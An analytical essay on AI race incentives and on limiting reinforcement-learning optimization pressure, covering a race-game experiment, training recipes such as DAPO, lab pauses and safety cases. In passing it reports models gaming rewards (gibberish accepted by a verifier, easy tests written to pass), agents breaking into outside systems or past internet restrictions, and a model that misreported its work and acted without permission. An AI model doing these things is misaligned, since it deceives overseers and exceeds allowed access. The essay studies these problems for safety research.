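In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a small race based on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, safe development is slower and more expensive, but unsafe developers risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs.

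In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won a £2 prize, which players split if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

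| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but there was almost no difference (−0.03 standard deviations). They had also expected participants' general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, but it didn't. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group later, and its participants came from a different mix of countries. When they adjusted for participants' backgrounds and attitudes to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

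Participants lost very little of the safety gain by choosing Unsafe more often. At the average rates of Unsafe play, a winner's risk of a setback was about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If the 10% group had chosen Unsafe only as often as the 60% group, its risk would have been 5.6%. The extra Unsafe choices therefore cancelled about 3% of the reduction. The design left little room for a larger effect, since even choosing Unsafe every time would have cancelled only about 16%.

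The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In a model that also included race position and the player's own previous move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next, because both players were responding to everything that had happened so far.

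The finding in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out players' first moves. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people copy risky behaviour than that falling behind causes it.

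A laboratory game like this can show that people take risks in response to a rival even if they don't especially like risk, but not how often companies would do the same. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, they compete for far more than £2, and their failures can hurt people outside the race. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

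### When restraint pays

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't in a competitor's own interest. It says that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, and that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits. Those supporters often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the paper's view when the hazard is high enough, even though the firms in it care only about their own profits. If the firms also counted the harm to everyone else, they would have more reason to hold back.

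Sharing technical progress could also remove much of the incentive to race. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because no lab can then get ahead and each takes into account all the hazard it adds. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can use what they publish.

Insurance and liability law can make a developer pay for harm to others. In the earlier linear example, a developer that weighed only a third of the harm in its decisions caused 9.00 units. An insurance premium equal to all the expected harm would reduce the harm to 1.00. But if β then halved, the developer would optimize harder and harm would double to 2.00. To keep it at 1.00, regulators would have to add a penalty that raised the developer's total payment to about 1.4 times the expected harm. Insurers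 also need loss records to set accurate premiums, and they have few or none for unprecedented disasters.

Buyers may reward reliability directly. Jensen and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to buy a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe, so its maker gives up little by investing in safety. The same could be true of a chatbot that hospitals use to check drug doses. If hospitals stopped buying it after a few visible mistakes, harder optimization could reduce sales well before average true reward peaked.

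Competitive pressure works best against failures that buyers can see. A hospital can compare two chatbots on 1,000 routine questions in an afternoon, but if one gives a fatal answer once in a million conversations, the comparison will almost certainly miss it. A company that keeps its old limit on how hard it optimizes, to avoid such failures, may lose the contract to one that scores slightly better on routine questions.

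## What developers have done, and what would hold a limit in place

Competition gives developers a reason to optimize harder when their reward improves, and published training recipes show that some have done so. Several recipes dropped the KL penalty once a more reliable reward replaced the reward model. When companies held back in 2026, they delayed training or cancelled a release, which is different from limiting optimization.

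### Recipes without a KL penalty

In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO*, an open recipe for training language models to reason at length about mathematics problems. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *DAPO* removes this penalty as "not necessary", on the grounds that a model can move far from its starting point when it learns to write long chains of reasoning.

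That suggests a tight KL budget would get in the way, but it doesn't show that training without one is safe. *DAPO* allows answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The chatbot team's 8 nats come to 0.02 nats per token over a 400-token answer, but only 0.0004 over an answer of that length, and a model could hardly learn a new way of reasoning with so little room. Keeping the rate at 0.02 nats per token would allow about 410 nats for the longest answers, which is enough to make almost any behaviour routine. A budget chosen for a chatbot therefore doesn't carry over to a reasoning model, and *DAPO* sets no other cap on how far the model can move in total.

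Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a better reason for dropping the penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. In mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a rule-based verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is then unnecessary, because developers no longer have to worry that the reward will be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation the reference model would use, and they think it may improve results.

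This is the extreme case of a tracking limit, where the reward improves so much that the limit disappears. *DAPO* makes the same trade, reducing errors in the reward and removing the KL limit. The researchers used a rule to compute the reward because reward models are prone to reward hacking. They also had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer, which made the rule less likely to misread a correct answer.

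On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, *DAPO* raised the score from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50%. The paper's breakdown of this gain has no entry for removing the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty would have lowered the score.

*DAPO* also loosened two other constraints on training. GRPO usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the model last sampled new answers. *DAPO* raised this threshold to 28% because the lower one kept unlikely tokens from becoming common. Both thresholds limit how fast the model changes but not how much it can change in total. If a token gained the maximum every time, it could go from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to near certainty in 38 rounds of sampling with the 20% threshold, or 28 rounds with the 28% threshold.

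The other limit on optimization in GRPO is that a question provides no learning signal if all the sampled answers are correct, so training slows down as the model improves. With 16 answers per question and 99% accuracy, about 85% of questions would provide no signal. *DAPO* replaces these with questions that the model still sometimes gets wrong, which keeps up the optimization pressure. This change brought the largest gain in the breakdown, from 42% to 50%.

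*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason in very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in removing the KL penalty, which discourages divergence from the original model. Other recipes kept the penalty, including *Visual-RFT* (2025), which trains models that work with images and also uses rewards that a program can check.

*MM-Zero* (2026) also includes a KL penalty, but measures it from the previous version of the policy. Like the reference resets described earlier, this limits how far the policy moves in each step but not in total. *MM-Zero* also uses a more fallible reward than an answer key. On hard questions, it scores each answer against the model's own majority answer, so a mistake earns full reward if the model makes it consistently.

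These recipes are a small sample and provide little information about the largest developers. *DAPO* says that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key technical details of how they trained their leading reasoning models.

### How far to trust an exact reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) supports the claim that rules are harder to exploit. The researchers used several verifiers to train models on mathematics problems. One was a small language model trained to check answers that had done well in tests on fixed sets of answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o independently judge answers to 1,000 training questions.

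After about 450 training iterations, this verifier's scores began to diverge sharply from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply, and training collapsed. In most of the exploits, the model answered with a single symbol or with gibberish, and the verifier accepted it. Neither the rule-based verifier nor an untrained version of the small model showed this instability. The verifier failed under optimization despite its strong test results, so a team that trained for longer because of those results would have made things worse.

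But even an exact rule covers only what it checks. In the earlier test-writing experiment, the model got around an exact count of passed tests by writing easy tests. Training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth as much penalty per token as a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. This pushes the model towards long wrong answers.

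Liu and colleagues corrected the formula. A cap on divergence would limit this kind of drift whatever caused it, including causes nobody has found yet, so there is reason to keep some cap even when the reward is nearly perfect.

A capable agent can also attack the computer systems around its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test, based on the hardest tasks in a hacking evaluation, of whether models would try to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, a later and more capable model, never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several lines of work, including "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". This fits the idea that a better reward reduces cheating, but the post doesn't isolate the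 effect of grading.

The post also doesn't give a KL divergence, a number of training steps or any other measure of how hard OpenAI optimized either model, so we can't tell whether the company used the better grading to optimize harder. Neither this post nor any of the recipes describes a developer that improved its reward and then deliberately optimized no harder than before. That is only weak evidence that nobody has, since a company has little reason to publish such a decision.

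### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said it paused partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and partly because early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a threshold OpenAI had set in advance in its safety framework.

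OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments better and extend its monitoring. It also said it was working on reward models that would better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. On August 28, it restarted the large run because its new safety and security requirements were in place, although some smaller runs stayed on hold. Neither announcement capped how far the restarted run could go.

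A pause like this delays optimization but doesn't necessarily reduce it. If the chatbot team stopped training at 5 nats, spent two weeks securing its servers and then continued to the peak at 12.3 nats, it would have no more margin against overoptimization than if it had trained to the peak without pausing. The pause could still make the system safer, because an agent that learned to cheat would have less access to the outside world.

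This kind of safety also takes extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimate that the computing power used to investigate the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Soon afterwards, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it described as a separate case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and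 sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

This decision resembles stopping training when an evaluation score drops, except that OpenAI acted at the release stage. The company hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If it keeps retraining until a version passes the same tests, those tests will become less reliable, as any reused evaluation does. The reported interview doesn't establish whether harder optimization caused the decline. New training tasks or a change in the reward could also have caused it.

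Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its latest model from that month to January, without waiting for an incident. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the decision as a way to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised to extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

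Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem to punish the company, although a one-day price change can have many causes. But the delay only postpones the start of pretraining, which comes before most optimization against a reward. Anthropic could still optimize the resulting model as hard as it likes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

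### Who could hold a company to a limit

A company that sets its own limit can remove it, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Competition makes developers less willing, so a lasting limit probably needs someone outside the company who can notice violations and make the company respond.

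Requiring a safety case can make a limit harder to change quietly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

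OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These safety cases bind only OpenAI, which also judges them. The company may take its decisions to an internal advisory group, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Both groups can question a weak argument, but neither is independent of OpenAI.

A safety case could limit optimization pressure directly if developers had to state how much optimization it covered. The chatbot team's case might cover training with a particular reward model, from a particular reference policy, up to 8 nats. If the team later wanted to train to 12 nats with a better reward model, it would need a new argument and new evidence. A safety case that covered only internet access and monitoring would let the team optimize harder without revising the case.

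In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, cooperation between companies and democratic governments on pace, and coordination between the United States and China on safety. His November essay calls for giving evaluators "employee-like access" and compares their role to bank supervision.

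Anthropic has already tried something similar by inviting Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in California, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This shows that outsiders with enough access can estimate something the public can't see. But the estimate covers the pace of capability gains, not how hard Anthropic optimizes against a given reward. Evaluators with the same access could ask for the reward models, reference policies and measured divergences behind each training run, though a company that invites evaluators can decide what to show them.

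Legislation could remove that discretion. Under Amodei's proposals, the largest developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Such a law could apply to optimization pressure only if it required risk assessments to include it.

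Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. He would have regulators block a model that crossed a threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", and he leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency. This would be a tracking limit, because a developer could cite a better reward model as the safety improvement that justifies a more capable system. The safety margin would then grow only if regulators required safety improvements that more than offset the extra capability.

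In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts Amodei's broader strategy. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example of good practice, and that its racing encourages other companies to race too. If he is right, voluntary restraint by a leading developer could fail even if the developer keeps its promises, because its progress would pressure everyone else.

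Existing law gives regulators less influence over training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses risks under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to externally deployed models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A decision to train for longer against a better reward model would normally fall under the framework only once the resulting model was in use. Examining the finished model could reveal some of the damage, but it wouldn't restore the margin the company gave up during training.

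Companies could also agree on standards among themselves. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. If the body required members to report optimization pressure in the same form, each company could at least compare its limits with its rivals'.

### A ceiling on capability

OpenAI has proposed that such common standards should limit how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman would let these limits change as human abilities develop and confidence in safety methods grows. A company whose model was about to cross a limit would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

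If the ceiling stayed fixed, more of the improvement in the reward would go toward safety than under a fixed KL budget. In the earlier best-of-n example, using the better reward model with the limit still at 4 nats cut the shortfall from 1.00 to 0.67. If a rule instead capped true reward at its old level, the developer would need only about 1.6 nats with the new reward model, or the best of 13 answers instead of 147, and the shortfall would fall to 0.27.

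That protection would disappear if the ceiling rose with each improvement in the reward. A capability ceiling also wouldn't always lead to gentler optimization, because a developer could reach the same ceiling by optimizing a weaker base model much harder.

OpenAI proposes basing the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is a serious weakness in a limit on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit while optimizing much harder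 against a reward.

OpenAI would focus the safety requirements for the first limit on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. This would address one danger of optimizing harder, but OpenAI would still need a way to show outsiders that its monitoring works.

### What an outsider can verify

OpenAI said that its training pause hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. A shared limit could reduce this problem only if companies or regulators could check that everyone followed it.

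Computing power is the easiest quantity to check, because chips, running time and electricity use leave records. Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics model on eight A100 processors for 27 hours, so a cloud provider's bill would show 216 processor-hours. Much larger runs also need large buildings and power supplies, which are harder to hide.

But a fixed amount of computing power doesn't mean a fixed amount of optimization. *DAPO* scored 50% on the 2024 AIME with half as many training steps as an earlier DeepSeek method, which scored 47% on the same base model. A developer that switched to the newer method and kept its step count the same could have optimized much harder. Computing power probably fell by less than half, because *DAPO* draws extra answers at each step. Still, computing records wouldn't show the change of method or which reward model the developer used.

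An evaluator could track optimization more closely by measuring KL divergence, and a few hundred answers could be enough. Suppose the reference policy's scores are normally distributed and the chatbot has moved 8 nats from it under a KL penalty. The log probability ratios of the chatbot's answers then have a standard deviation of 4 nats. If the true divergence is similar across prompts, one answer to each of 400 randomly chosen prompts would give the average divergence to within about 0.4 nats, with 95% confidence.

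The harder problem is access, because the evaluator needs the probabilities of the same answers under both the trained model and the original reference policy, and has to know that the company supplied the right models. If the company presented a partly trained checkpoint as the reference, the divergence would look much smaller than it was. To prevent this, the company could give the evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of the reference model's weights before training, and the evaluator could later check the supplied weights against it.

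The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the original model hadn't already been optimized. The evaluator would also have to choose the test prompts without telling the company, and measure the complete system that users receive. An evaluator who saw only the model's public replies couldn't calculate the divergence, because the replies don't include their probabilities under the reference policy.

Reward quality is even harder to verify, because nobody can count it or calculate it from the models alone. People have to judge answers, including the unusual ones that strong optimization finds. The company usually knows more than the evaluator about where its reward model might fail. If a good result would let it optimize harder, the company also has a reason to emphasize the tests on which the reward model improved.

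A fixed KL limit, like a fixed q, is easier for the evaluator to check than one that rises as the reward model improves. With a rising limit, the evaluator has to verify the improvement as well as the divergence, and then agree on how many extra nats the improvement justifies. But when the team replaces its base model, even a fixed limit needs new trials, and the evaluator would need access to them before approving the old limit for the new model.
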